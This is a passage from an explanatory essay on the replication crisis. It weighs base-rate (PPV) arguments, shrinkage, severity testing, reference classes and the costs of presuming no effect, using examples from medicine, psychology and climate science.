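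The PPV hardly changes. It changes most for well-powered trials, where it falls because a powerful study also detects effects slightly below the cut-off, which now count as false. Neves and colleagues conclude that Ioannidis's result doesn't depend on effects being exactly zero or all the same size. The result still depends on his priors and his bias term, which the simulation uses unchanged, so Goodman and Greenland's objections to those also apply to the simulation.

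"False" also now has a much milder meaning. In the row for well-run early-phase trials, one hypothesis in six is true. If the effects follow a single bell curve with a sixth of them beyond 0.5, its standard deviation is 0.36, and about half of the hypotheses counted as false have effects between 0.2 and 0.5. Many people would welcome a treatment that improved their condition by 0.4 standard deviations. Neves and colleagues accept that their cut-off is arbitrary and that estimating the size of an effect may matter more than classifying it.

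### Doubt as shrinkage

A reader who agrees that no effect is exactly zero can still doubt that effects are as large as reported. Bird suggests, as one response to the replication crisis, that people accept the current state of fields like social psychology and adjust their credence in published results. A reader who assigns no probability to an effect of exactly zero would make that adjustment by shrinking each estimate toward zero.

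Suppose that true effects in a field spread around zero in a bell curve with standard deviation *t*, and that a study measures one of them with standard error *s*. Bayes' rule then gives a weighted average of zero and the observed effect, in which each gets a weight of one divided by its variance (1/*t*² for zero and 1/*s*² for the observation). This simplifies to

best estimate = observed effect × t² / (t² + s²)

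The remaining uncertainty is also a bell curve, with variance *t*²*s*² / (*t*² + *s*²).

Suppose a study with about 50 people in each of two groups, for which *s* is about 0.2, finds an effect of 0.5 (p = 0.012). If *t* is also 0.2, the factor is 0.04/0.08, so the best estimate is 0.25, half the published figure. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.14, which puts the estimate about 1.8 standard deviations above zero, so the probability that the effect is positive is about 96%.

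A reader could therefore be nearly sure that the effect exists and still expect a repeat of the study to fail. A second study of the same size would have to find an effect of at least 0.39 to be significant. The true effect is probably around 0.25, and the second study would have its own random error, so its chance of reaching 0.39 is only 28%. The next table shows how these probabilities depend on the spread of effects the reader expects.

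| Expected spread (t) | Best estimate | Chance that the effect is positive | Chance that it exceeds 0.2 | Chance that an equal-sized repeat is significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 87% | 13% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 96% | 64% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 99% | 89% | 56% |

The expected spread, *t*, replaces the prior odds. A surprising claim with no tested theory behind it belongs in the first row, where the reader gives it an 87% chance of having the right sign but expects almost no effect. Two readers who disagree about *t* will disagree about the finding, much as two readers with different base rates would, though readers can estimate *t* from earlier studies. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn proposed shrinking the results of randomised trials in this way in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020).

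Shrinkage also explains why estimated effects tend to get smaller when researchers repeat a study, even without bad practice. If true effects have a spread of 0.2 and each study adds random error of 0.2, the estimates have a spread of 0.28, so the largest ones are mostly too large. Senn (2008) made this point in reply to Ioannidis, who had given significance testing and early stopping a large role in explaining disappointing follow-up studies. Senn agreed that selective reporting may contribute, but thought a "regression to the truth" would happen anyway. Wilson and colleagues estimate that shrinkage accounts for about 70% of the drop in effect sizes in the psychology replications, or 40% to 50% under other plausible assumptions.

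### Errors of sign and size

Even if no effect is exactly zero, a significant finding can get the effect's direction wrong or exaggerate its size. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called these type S (sign) and type M (magnitude) errors in a 2014 article and urged researchers to estimate the risk of both when they plan or interpret a study.

If the true effect in the earlier study with 50 people per group is 0.1, the study reaches significance only about 8% of the time. The significant estimates are at least 0.39 in absolute value and average 0.48, nearly five times the true effect, and about 9% of them point the wrong way. If the true effect is 0.5, the study reaches significance 70% of the time, and the significant estimates average 0.6 and almost never point the wrong way. The risks of exaggerating the effect and getting its direction wrong both depend on the ratio of the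 true effect to the standard error, called the signal-to-noise ratio.

Neves and colleagues measured sign errors and exaggeration in their simulations. Low power and bias made both worse and lowered the PPV. In the worst cases, where most effects were close to zero, the typical published estimate was up to 15 times too large. When more of the "false" effects were moderate, both errors were less of a problem, even though the PPV was no better. Effects of 0.4 and 0.001 both count as false in the PPV, but only the second is likely to mislead anyone about direction.

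### What 180,000 studies suggest

Nobody knows the true signal-to-noise ratio of a single study, but one can estimate the distribution of these ratios across a field. Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) did this in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism* for 16 datasets containing about 180,000 studies from medicine, psychology, economics, education, ecology and other subjects.

Van Zwet and colleagues describe each result by its z-value, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, so p = 0.05 corresponds to a z-value of 1.96 in either direction. A z-value equals the study's true signal-to-noise ratio plus random error with a standard deviation of 1. Across many studies, z-values are therefore more spread out than the true ratios by a known amount, and removing that amount gives the spread of the true ratios. Van Zwet and colleagues fitted a blend of four bell curves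 centred on zero, and also estimated how much less likely a non-significant result was to appear in print than a significant one. It was only 8% as likely in one collection of biomedical confidence intervals, and 56% as likely in the trial registries of the United States and Europe.

They then calculated what would happen if someone repeated each study exactly. The table gives their results for seven of the datasets. A repeat "succeeds" if its result is significant and in the same direction as the original.

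| Dataset | Significant results, corrected for publication bias | Repeat succeeds if p = 0.05 | Direction right if p = 0.05 | Repeat succeeds, all significant results | Direction right, all significant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane reviews of medical treatments | 28% | 30% | 90% | 60% | 97% |
| Clinical trial registries | 33% | 30% | 85% | 73% | 97% |
| Meta-analyses in psychology | 32% | 30% | 81% | 74% | 96% |
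| Education programmes | 34% | 32% | 88% | 70% | 97% |
| Cognitive neuroscience | 35% | 36% | 96% | 62% | 99% |
| Economics papers | 42% | 38% | 96% | 70% | 99% |
| Biomedical p-values | 52% | 44% | 97% | 76% | over 99% |

In a set of about 27,500 clinical trials from the Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on medical treatments, a trial picked at random has a 26% chance of giving a significant result in the same direction when repeated. For a trial with p = 0.05, that chance is only 30%, yet the direction is right 90% of the time. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) quotes a similar replication figure, about 29%, from an earlier analysis of the same database by van Zwet and Steven Goodman. In a collection of research on intelligence, a p-value of 0.05 lowers the chance of a successful repeat from 47% to 41%, because studies there often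 have smaller p-values.

The low replication figures come from low power. Van Zwet and colleagues estimate that only between 12% and 33% of studies, depending on the dataset, have at least an 80% chance of reaching significance. Studies with only a 20% chance are so common that the one in five that reach significance make up a good part of the significant literature, and most of those will not reach significance again when repeated. Even a well-powered study, with exactly an 80% chance of significance, can easily give p = 0.42 on one occasion and p = 0.0000016 on another.

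As with the PPV, these calculations lose little accuracy when negative results go unpublished, but a lot when researchers turn negative results into positives. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) explains that publication bias changes how many papers report a given p-value, but not the mix of true effects among those papers.

In the field with 100 true hypotheses out of 1,000, suppose the 900 false hypotheses have effects that are tiny but not quite zero. About half of the 45 false positives would then point in the right direction by luck, so about 82% of the 125 significant findings would have the right sign. The estimates for real fields are 96% or more. If they are right, at most about 8% of significant findings come from effects that are practically zero, and a PPV of 64% is far too pessimistic for honestly conducted and reported research.

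The method corrects for missing results, but its conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that each published estimate is unbiased. In observational research, the "true effect" in these calculations is whatever the study would find with unlimited participants, which can include the influence of hidden causes. The link between carrying matches and lung cancer would therefore count as a finding with the right direction. Van Zwet and colleagues do not extend their optimism to studies whose design or analysis gives good reason for distrust, and they name unplanned analyses, fraud and paper mills (businesses that sell fake articles) as major concerns. They also warn that not every result is typical of their collections, and a claim that people can sense the future certainly is not.

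For a new study with a plan published in advance, they suggest that a z-value between 2 and 3 gives roughly a 90% chance that the direction is right and a 50% chance that a repeat would be significant. This is a more favourable starting point than a 10% prior, but it answers an easier question. A patient who knows the direction of a drug's effect still doesn't know whether the drug is worth taking.

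### Can an effect be exactly zero after all?

Some claims do seem to allow for an exact zero. Frick (1995), in *A reply to Edgell*, argued that researchers who test theories usually want to know whether one thing influences another at all, not how much. As an example of an exact equality, Frick cited physicists' belief that all electrons have the same mass.

Randomised experiments are also a likely place to find effects of exactly zero. Assigning people to groups by chance breaks the background links that made all of Meehl and Lykken's comparisons significant. This leaves only the effect of the treatment, and some treatments do nothing. In Bem's first experiment, if the future can't influence the present, a picture that the computer picks after the click has exactly zero effect on the click.

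Van Zwet and colleagues answer that even a true zero doesn't stay zero in practice. People in the control group may get hold of the treatment, participants may respond to what they think the experimenter expects, and some drop out for reasons related to the treatment. This is true of many experiments, but it concerns the measured difference, not the claim about its cause. If a faulty random number generator gave Bem's students a tiny advantage, the difference would be real and precognition would still be false. Even a reader who thinks that no measured difference is ever exactly zero can reasonably put a lump of probability on "the proposed cause does nothing" for such claims.

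Two years before their paper with Harris, Brent Wilson and John Wixted had tried to estimate how many of the hypotheses psychologists test are exactly null. They counted sign reversals, cases in which a replication finds an effect in the opposite direction from the original study. If an effect is exactly zero, the replication will point the other way half the time. If true effects always kept their direction, the share of true nulls would be twice the share of reversals. About 25% of the social psychology replications reversed, which implied that about half of the hypotheses were null.

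The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack rejects this inference in a blog post, *Wilson and Wixted's False False-Positive Rates*, because estimates of small real effects also change sign when studies are noisy. A study with 10% power has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.65, and random error gives its estimate the wrong sign about 26% of the time. A field in which every effect is real but every study has 10% power would therefore produce the same 25% of reversals.

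Schimmack also looked at a later project that ran 30 replications of ten social psychology studies, all of which had already failed to replicate once. Seven of the 30 estimates reversed direction. By Wilson and Wixted's formula, 47% of the effects would be exactly zero, but an average power of about 17%, which Schimmack estimated from the replications' z-values, could explain the reversals equally well. The data were too sparse to choose between these explanations, and Schimmack's upper limit on the share of false positives could lie anywhere between 11% and 100%.

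The two explanations make little difference to a reader of one of those original papers, since either way the effect was close to zero compared with the noise and a repeat was likely to fail. They matter more to a researcher deciding whether to run a larger study, which could find a small effect but not one that doesn't exist. Schimmack proposes replacing the null of exactly zero with a range of effects too small to matter, such as those below 0.2 standard deviations, and making studies large enough to show whether an effect lies inside that range. Only two of the replications in that project were large enough to rule out effects of that size.

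## The objection that hypotheses have no base rate

Schimmack's range of negligible effects gives "true" and "false" a workable meaning, so in principle someone could count the true hypotheses in a field. Some critics think this count still wouldn't be a guide to any particular hypothesis. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, the economist Aris Spanos and the psychologist Richard Morey defend significance tests against the base-rate argument, which they think falsely compares hypotheses to patients. In *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, Mayo and Morey (2017) call the PPV and related figures "not relevant for evaluating statistical tests" and say these figures distract people from the evidence.

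### Patients and hypotheses

A disease has a base rate because we can count how many people in a population have it. Mayo and Spanos are frequentists, who use "probability" only for how often something happens when a process repeats. To them, a hypothesis such as "this drug lowers blood pressure" is either true or false. Nobody drew it from an urn in which 10% of the hypotheses are true, so 10% isn't its probability.

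Mayo (2024), in *Abandon Statistical Significance and Bayesian Epistemology*, makes the same objection even to random draws from a real population. If 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, a random draw has a 0.1% chance of picking a sick person. Mayo thinks it is a fallacy to conclude that Jill, if the draw picks her, has a 0.1% chance of being sick. She compares this to saying that a particular 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. The method produces intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time, but any one interval either contains it or doesn't.

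There is also the practical objection that manufacturers can check a medical test on samples they know to be positive or negative, but nobody can look up which hypotheses are true. Spanos (2025), in *Revisiting the Replication Crisis and the Untrustworthiness of Empirical Evidence*, therefore accuses Ioannidis of "plucking numbers from thin air". Even *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026), which treats the PPV as a fair measure of reproducibility, concedes that the PPV's true value is hard to calculate. But researchers can sometimes estimate a quantity for a group without knowing it for any member. Van Zwet and colleagues, for example, estimated the spread of true signal-to-noise ratios across thousands of studies.

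In *TragiComedy hour*, Mayo (2016) accepts the comparison with medical tests where the work really is screening, as with disease, airport bag checks and genetics laboratories that test huge numbers of genes. *Noisy Hypotheses in the Age of Discovery Science* (2016) explains that the PPV can also have a frequentist meaning, as the chance that a result picked at random from all the significant results in a batch is true. So the disagreement is about whether a reader can learn anything about one result from the PPV of its batch.

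### How severely the claim was tested

Mayo prefers to ask how well a study has tested a claim, which she calls the *severity* of the test. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have given a result that agreed with it less well if the claim were false.

Spanos applies this to births in Cyprus. Of 9,930 babies born there in 2020, 5,190 (52.3%) were boys. If boys and girls were equally likely, a share of boys that high would be very rare (p = 0.000003). Severity then helps to judge how far above 50% the true share is. If it were exactly 51%, a sample of this size would show less than 52.3% boys about 99% of the time, so the claim that the true share is above 51% passes with a severity of 0.99. The claim that it is above 52% has a severity of only 0.70, and the claim that it is above 53% has a severity of 0.07. The data are good evidence for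 the first claim, weak evidence for the second and no evidence for the third.

Severity also guards against reading too much into a result that is not significant. In an example from Spanos (2010), in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, 50.3% of 2,000 newborns are boys (p = 0.39). Biologists usually put the true share at about 51.2%, and the claim that it is no higher than that has a severity of only 0.79. The claim reaches 0.90 only when the limit is raised to 51.7%. (Spanos words his conclusion the other way round, as evidence that the share is *at least* 51.7%, but his calculation supports an upper limit.)

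For the *Thinker* experiment, the claim that the pictures lower belief has a severity of about 0.985, and the claim that they lower it by more than 0.2 standard deviations has a severity of about 0.93. The large replication by Sanchez and colleagues ruled out an effect of more than 0.2 standard deviations. Mayo would not have relied on these figures alone, because she wants researchers to check a test's assumptions first and agrees with Fisher that an isolated significant result is not enough. A reader who followed her would have waited for a second experiment, as the sceptical Bayesian would.

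### Do significance tests commit the base-rate fallacy?

The philosopher Colin Howson argued in 1997 that Mayo's reasoning commits the base-rate fallacy. He used the Harvard problem, where a patient who tests positive has only a 2% chance of being sick. The positive result seems to meet Mayo's conditions, since it agrees with the claim that the patient is sick and a healthy patient would have tested negative 95% of the time. Howson called Mayo's account of testing "demonstrably unsound".

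Peter Achinstein, another philosopher, imagined a much better test. It detects 80% of cases and gives a false positive for only two in 100,000 healthy people, but the disease affects one person in 10 million. A positive result has a Bayes factor of 40,000, but the patient's chance of being sick is still only 0.4%. Achinstein concluded that passing a severe test isn't a good enough reason to believe a hypothesis.

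In his 2010 article, Spanos answers that significance tests are for statistical hypotheses, which concern the unknown process that produced the data, such as whether more than 5% of the people who test positive are sick. Testing such a hypothesis takes data on many people. "Joan has the disease" doesn't qualify, because Joan is a single observation. In the critics' examples, every probability is also known in advance, so there is nothing to learn about the process, and working out Joan's chances is only arithmetic. Spanos adds that a medical test has fixed error rates, whereas the power of a significance test depends on sample size.

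In *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, Dethier reviews the exchange and agrees that Howson's charge fails. Fisher distinguished problems where the data allow Bayes' theorem to be used from problems that call for a significance test, and Mayo says that frequentists should use a prior when a real frequency supplies one. Achinstein's objection is harder to dismiss, because people want to know how probable a hypothesis is.

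Dethier replies that people also want knowledge, which takes more than a high probability. If you hold one of 10,000 lottery tickets, the chance that you lost is 99.99%, but many philosophers would say that you don't *know* you lost, because you would believe the same thing if you had won. On this view, error rates are valuable because they measure how far a conclusion depends on the truth. Like the ticket holder, someone who disbelieves every surprising paper because of the base rate will usually be right, but they would also disbelieve the true ones.

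Mayo (2014) discusses her own counterexample in *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat*. Isaac lives in Fewready, a town where only one student in 1,000 is ready for college. He passes a college-readiness test that is wrong 5% of the time, and someone who goes by the base rate gives him a 2% chance of being ready. A student with the same score from a town full of well-prepared students would get a much higher estimate. Dethier points out that where people live in the United States is often a proxy for their race because of segregation, so a prior of this kind can carry old discrimination into new decisions. Isaac also seems to have had no reason to take the test.

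The last point is easier to answer than the others. Each pass multiplies the odds by 19, so three independent passes would raise Isaac's chance to 87%. The unfairness to Isaac is real, but it concerns how to treat a person, and a scientific claim has no right to equal treatment. A researcher might have that right if a university judged job applicants by their field's replication record.

The two sides disagree less about what counts as evidence. Mayo argues that if evidence of a disease required a high probability of having it, no test could find evidence of a rare disease. Bayesians would also count a positive result in the Harvard problem as evidence, since it multiplies the odds of disease by 19. In a comment on Mayo's post, the statistician Yudi Pawitan says that specialists in rare nerve diseases treat such results as a reason to do further tests. Further testing is also a sensible response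 to a surprising finding with a 25% chance of being true.

### Rewarding safe hypotheses

Mayo also worries that judging research by its PPV rewards safe, dull hypotheses. Ioannidis advised researchers to aim large studies at questions where the prior is already high, and Bird suggested that fields look for ways to generate hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Either change would raise the PPV without more careful testing.

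Ranking fields by PPV can favor a careless field that tests safe ideas over a careful field that tests bold ones. Suppose the careful field is the one with 100 true hypotheses out of 1,000 and a PPV of 64%. The careless field has the same power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 15%, but half its hypotheses are true, so its PPV is 84%. People also learn less from testing safe hypotheses. A significant result with a Bayes factor of 16 raises the probability of a claim from 10% to 64%, but it raises the probability of a safer claim only from 90% to 99%.

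This is a good reason for funders and journals not to treat the PPV as a target. It matters less to readers, who want to know what to believe and aren't rewarding anyone. Bird defends testing bold ideas. Spanos criticizes Bird's advice more harshly, saying it rests on a misunderstanding of how testing works, because researchers learn from a good test whether or not it rejects the null hypothesis.

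### Which population?

Autzen is willing to give hypotheses prior probabilities, but he thinks Bird's are too coarse. Any case belongs to many groups, and the base rate depends on which group one chooses. This is called the *reference class problem*.

Autzen describes a sexually active, middle-aged gay man in London who takes an HIV test. The test detects 97% of infections and gives a false positive for 10% of uninfected people. According to a 2016 report, 2.3 in every 1,000 men in the United Kingdom had HIV, compared with 135 in every 1,000 gay and bisexual men in London. A positive result means a 2% chance of infection if the doctor starts from the first figure and a 60% chance if the doctor starts from the second. Both calculations are correct, but the first ignores relevant facts the doctor knows about the patient.

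Hypotheses have the same problem, so Autzen uses Ioannidis's separate priors for different kinds of research. He leaves out bias here, although he thinks it matters.

| Type of research | Prior | Power | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 1 in 2 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| Meta-analysis | 1 in 4 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Exploratory epidemiology | 1 in 11 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Exploratory research that tests huge numbers of hypotheses | 1 in 1,001 | 0.2 | 0.004 |

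Autzen concludes that a single low prior for "biomedical hypotheses" can't explain failed replications. Using the average prior would require knowing how common each kind of research is. The average also depends heavily on what counts as one hypothesis. A screen of 30,000 genes at an alpha of 0.05 gives about 1,500 false positives, as many as 60,000 randomised trials would give if half of the treatments worked.

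Autzen explains that a hypothesis tested by meta-analysis gets a higher prior because researchers rarely do a meta-analysis unless earlier studies have already supported the hypothesis. The prior is therefore really an "informal posterior". But a meta-analysis pools those earlier studies, so if they are the reason for the prior of 1 in 4, they shouldn't raise the probability again as part of the pooled result. Autzen's 0.84 may count the same evidence twice and so be too high.

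### What the formula assumes about the alternative

The PPV formula uses power for the true hypotheses and alpha for the false ones. Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, objects that the formula works only if the alternative hypothesis is the exact negation of the null. Power is calculated for one particular effect size, and "the effect is 0.5" is not the negation of "the effect is zero", because the effect could also be 0.4.

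Suppose a study has 64 people in each of two groups, which gives it a power of 0.8 to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. If a hypothesis counts as true only when the effect is at least 0.5, an effect of 0.4 makes it false. But the study would detect an effect of 0.4 about 60% of the time, far more often than the 5% that the formula uses for false hypotheses. Machete also objects that the formula uses the same power for every real effect, although larger effects are easier to detect.

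These objections are correct, but the formula can largely be reinterpreted to meet them. Power can stand for the average over all the real effects in a field, and alpha for the average rate at which negligible effects come out significant. When Neves and colleagues let effects vary continuously in their simulations, most of Ioannidis's figures changed by only a few percentage points. Machete's own calculations also support one use of the formula, because they show that a stricter alpha lowers the share of false findings, even though studies then miss more real effects. Reinterpreting the formula doesn't answer Machete's remaining objection, that nobody can calculate the prior in practice.

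### Narrowing the class

Bayesians answer that a prior is a degree of belief, which a frequency can inform without determining. Achinstein accepted that Mayo's charge of fallacy would be right if he were talking about frequencies, but said he was concerned with what it is reasonable to believe. If you know only that someone picked Jill at random from a population where 1 person in 1,000 is sick, you have no reason to put her chance of being sick at anything other than 0.1% until you learn that she has symptoms.

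A reader of a scientific paper can do the same. Suppose it is the mid-1970s, and a new trial reports that antibiotics before bowel surgery significantly reduce complications. Assume the trial has a power of 0.8, so a significant result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 16.

At first the reader knows only that the claim is a biomedical finding. If one in ten biomedical hypotheses is true, as in Bird's example of Prof. S, the claim has a 64% chance of being true.

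The reader then learns that the study is a good randomised trial. Ioannidis gives treatments tested in such trials a prior of 50%, which raises the chance that the effect is real to 94%.

Finally, the reader finds out that several earlier trials had also favoured antibiotics. Ioannidis's prior for questions that already have several good trials is 67%. The reader should update this only on the new trial, since the prior already accounts for the earlier ones, and the chance becomes 97%. Even this may be too cautious. Autzen cites an assessment by Ioannidis and Joseph Lau that the first five trials, with about 300 patients in total, had provided enough evidence by 1971.

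Narrowing the class can also lower the probability. Bapineuzumab, an antibody against Alzheimer's disease, would get a prior of 50% if classed only as a treatment in a large randomised trial. Bird's doubts about the theory behind it suggested a prior closer to 10%. A significant benefit in the trials would have raised the probability that the drug works to 94% with the first prior and 64% with the second.

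Each narrower class has fewer comparable cases to count, and the narrowest contains only the hypothesis itself. At some point the reader has to rely on judgement, and two careful readers may end up with different priors. Frequentists avoid this problem by not assigning such probabilities. But stopping at the broadest class isn't neutral either, as the HIV example shows.

### Judging a study and judging a claim

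Mayo and Spanos are right that significance tests don't commit the base-rate fallacy, and that a field's PPV doesn't measure the quality of any one study. In his lecture notes *Statistical Inferences vs. Probabilistic Deductions* (2019), Spanos complains that the PPV makes a study "guilty of untrustworthy evidence by association". He thinks the main problem in published research is that researchers analyse data with models whose assumptions the data violate, which a base rate can't reveal. Spanos reports that he and a colleague reanalysed some of the most cited papers on the Phillips curve, the relationship between inflation and unemployment. They reproduced the original numbers with minor differences, but found that every paper relied on assumptions that did not hold. A reader who can check a study this way should give its details more weight than the record of its field.

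Most readers can't do that, and they still have to decide how much to believe. Severity can justify some doubt about a surprising claim without any prior, but it gives them only part of an answer. Bem's data agreed with precognition, but a flawed procedure or a flexible analysis could have produced the same data if precognition didn't exist, so the claim had not passed a severe test. However, the same flaws could occur in an experiment on whether practice improves memory, and hardly anyone would demand as much evidence for that. If the two experiments had the same design and p-value, they would be equally severe. The reason to believe the memory result more is what people already knew about memory and precognition, and a prior is a way to put that knowledge into the calculation.

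## The objection that presuming no effect favours one kind of error

Starting from "no effect" makes false alarms rarer and missed effects more common. Wrongly doubting that people can sense the future does little harm, but a doctor who wrongly doubts that a drug causes heart attacks may go on prescribing it. When the claimed effect is a harm, patients or the public usually suffer when it is missed. Some critics therefore see starting from doubt as a bias that people mistake for caution.

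### Greenland's charge of "nullism"

In the lecture slides *Meta-statistics*, Greenland (2026) calls this bias "nullism", meaning the habit of reading ambiguous evidence as support for no effect. He also objects to the assumption, which he finds throughout the literature on the replication crisis, that researchers have reasons to discover effects but never to dismiss them.

His main example is a 2017 *JAMA* study by Brown and colleagues of children whose mothers took SSRIs or similar antidepressants during pregnancy. These children had autism at 1.59 times the rate of other children, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.17 to 2.17. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the mothers in another way, the estimate hardly changed, at 1.61, but the interval widened to 0.997–2.59 and the p-value rose to 0.0505. They concluded that exposure in the womb "was not associated with autism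 spectrum disorder".

A rate two and a half times as high fitted the same data about as well as no difference did. Brown and colleagues had also pooled earlier studies and found a ratio of 1.7 (1.1 to 2.6). Combining that with the new result gives about 1.7 again, with a narrower interval of 1.2 to 2.3. The new study therefore strengthened the evidence for an association, although Brown and colleagues concluded that there was none.

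Women who take antidepressants in pregnancy differ from other women, most obviously in being depressed, and such a difference could raise the ratio in every study. Greenland isn't arguing that the drugs cause autism. He objects that people in the field wanted to explain the whole association by such differences, although "no effect" was not especially plausible. Serotonin, the chemical messenger that these drugs act on, is involved in the growth of the embryo's brain.

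Presuming no effect can also hide benefits. In 2016 Seliger and colleagues reported a "null association" between statins, which lower cholesterol, and glioma, a brain tumour. Long-term users had 0.75 times the odds of a tumour, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.17. They said this did not support two earlier studies, which had found odds ratios of 0.72 and 0.76. Greenland pooled the three studies and got an odds ratio of 0.75, with p = 0.0016.

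*The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* describes a more serious case, a trial of the painkiller Vioxx. The researchers counted 10 heart attacks and similar events among patients on Vioxx and 7 among patients on an older drug, and wrote that the results "demonstrated no difference". If the groups were about equal in size, these numbers are compatible with Vioxx carrying anywhere from about half to nearly four times the risk of the older drug. The manufacturer later withdrew Vioxx and faced more than 4,200 lawsuits.

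In all these cases, researchers treated a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, which is a mistake whatever one's prior. A sceptic who uses the exact p-value avoids this mistake. The pooled statin result could raise a 10% prior probability of an association to as much as 80%, by the formula of Sellke and colleagues.

Greenland's point about incentives matters more to a sceptic. Ioannidis's bias term only turns negative results into positive ones, but a company that sells a drug would rather not find side effects. If researchers in the field with 100 true hypotheses out of 1,000 reported 30% of their significant results as negative, the PPV would stay at 64%, because true and false positives would shrink in proportion. But the share of negative results that hide a real effect would rise from 2.3% to 4.8%. *Hollow Hunt for Harms* likewise argues that the way researchers study medicines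 makes the drugs look safer than they are.

### What a prior is worth in data

Greenland also criticises the priors. He calls a 50% probability of exactly no effect "a massive null bias", even though it looks neutral. He gauges the strength of a prior by how much data it would take to produce it.

When a trial compares how often two equal groups end up in hospital, a bell-curve prior centred on "no difference", with a standard deviation of *s* on a logarithmic scale, carries about as much information as a trial with 4/*s*² hospital admissions that found no difference. One trial of the drug ivermectin against Covid used a prior with *s* = 0.3, which the researchers called "weakly informative". That prior was equivalent to about 45 admissions or deaths. The trial's own comparison had 61, so the prior supplied about 42% of the information in the result. A lump of probability at exactly zero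 has *s* = 0, which corresponds to an infinitely large trial that found no difference.

The infinite trial overstates the case a little, because the lump gets only half the weight and a clearly significant result can still outweigh it. But Greenland is right that anyone who uses a lump should justify it. *Confirming the Null* (2024) says the same of default hypotheses in general. Physics can justify a lump for precognition, but it can hardly justify one for a drug that doctors prescribe because it acts on the brain.

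### Inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Certifying that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should require much stronger evidence than certifying that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk". In Rudner's drug example, the claim of *no* harm needs the strong evidence.

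In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas extended the argument to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. Her examples are studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A stricter significance threshold makes needless regulation of industry less likely, but it also makes scientists more likely to miss a real danger to the public. Larger studies would reduce both errors, but a two-year study with 200 rats already cost about $3 million. With 50 rats at each dose, scientists would not notice if a dose caused one extra cancer per 100 rats, and regulators might then treat that dose as safe. By comparison, US agencies accepted a lifetime cancer risk of only one in a million from chemicals that damage DNA.

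Even counting tumours involves choosing which kind of error to risk. Three groups of pathologists read the same liver slides from a 1978 Dow Chemical study and got three different counts. The paper industry requested the third reading, in 1990, in which seven experts settled disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation afterwards. Pathologists who call every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers, but if they call them all malignant they will report some that aren't there. Hiding the doses from the pathologists couldn't fully solve this problem, because the slides from rats on the two higher doses also showed obvious liver damage.

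### Believing and acting

Other philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, replied that scientists need not weigh the consequences of error. Jeffrey thought they should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. This answer is weak, since people can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a claim about it. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* adds that people who assess the risks of chemicals now mostly estimate the size of a risk instead of sorting substances into safe and unsafe. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Douglas's example of the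 slides is a better argument, because there the consequences of error bear on the data before anyone calculates a probability.

For a reader, the separation between believing and acting is still useful. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to withdraw a painkiller that may cause heart attacks. Let the cost of withdrawing a harmless drug be 1 and the cost of leaving a harmful one on sale be 9. If the probability of harm is *p*, withdrawing the drug has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 1, and leaving it on sale has an expected cost of *p* × 9. Withdrawing it is better when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 10%. In general, the threshold is

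cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed harm)

A sceptic who puts the probability of harm at 20% should therefore withdraw the drug, even though she thinks it is probably harmless. The expected loss is 0.8 if she withdraws it and 1.8 if she leaves it on sale.

This answers one part of the objection, that doubt must lead to inaction. People sometimes try to be cautious by raising the probability of harm, but then they count the seriousness of a missed harm twice, because the low threshold for acting already allows for it. If the regulator raises her estimate from 20% to 50% because heart attacks are serious, she multiplies the odds by 4. If she does this for every drug and then applies the 10% threshold, she will withdraw drugs whose real probability of harm is only about 3%.

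The consequences of the two errors don't always favour acting, either. A false alarm about antidepressants could lead pregnant women to stop taking drugs they need, so missing a harm may be much less than nine times as bad as raising a false alarm.

The choice of prior remains open. Suppose a study gives a Bayes factor of 5 in favour of a drug being harmful. A regulator who started with a 10% probability of harm is now at 36% and withdraws the drug, while one who started at 2% is at 9% and leaves it on sale. They agree about the data and how bad each kind of error would be, and disagree only because their priors differ.

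### Reversing the null in climate science

Climate scientists have publicly debated whether to presume no effect. Trenberth (2011), in *Attribution of climate variations and trends to human influences and natural variability*, objected that studies of particular climate changes still started from the null hypothesis that humans have no influence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had already called global warming "unequivocal" and "very likely" due to human activities. Trenberth proposed reversing the null, so that researchers would have to show that humans had *not* played a part.

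He argued that presuming no effect causes researchers to miss too many real effects. In his example, if average temperature rises by one standard deviation, a single reading from the warmer climate would pass the usual significance test only about 17% of the time, so the test would miss the warming about 83% of the time.

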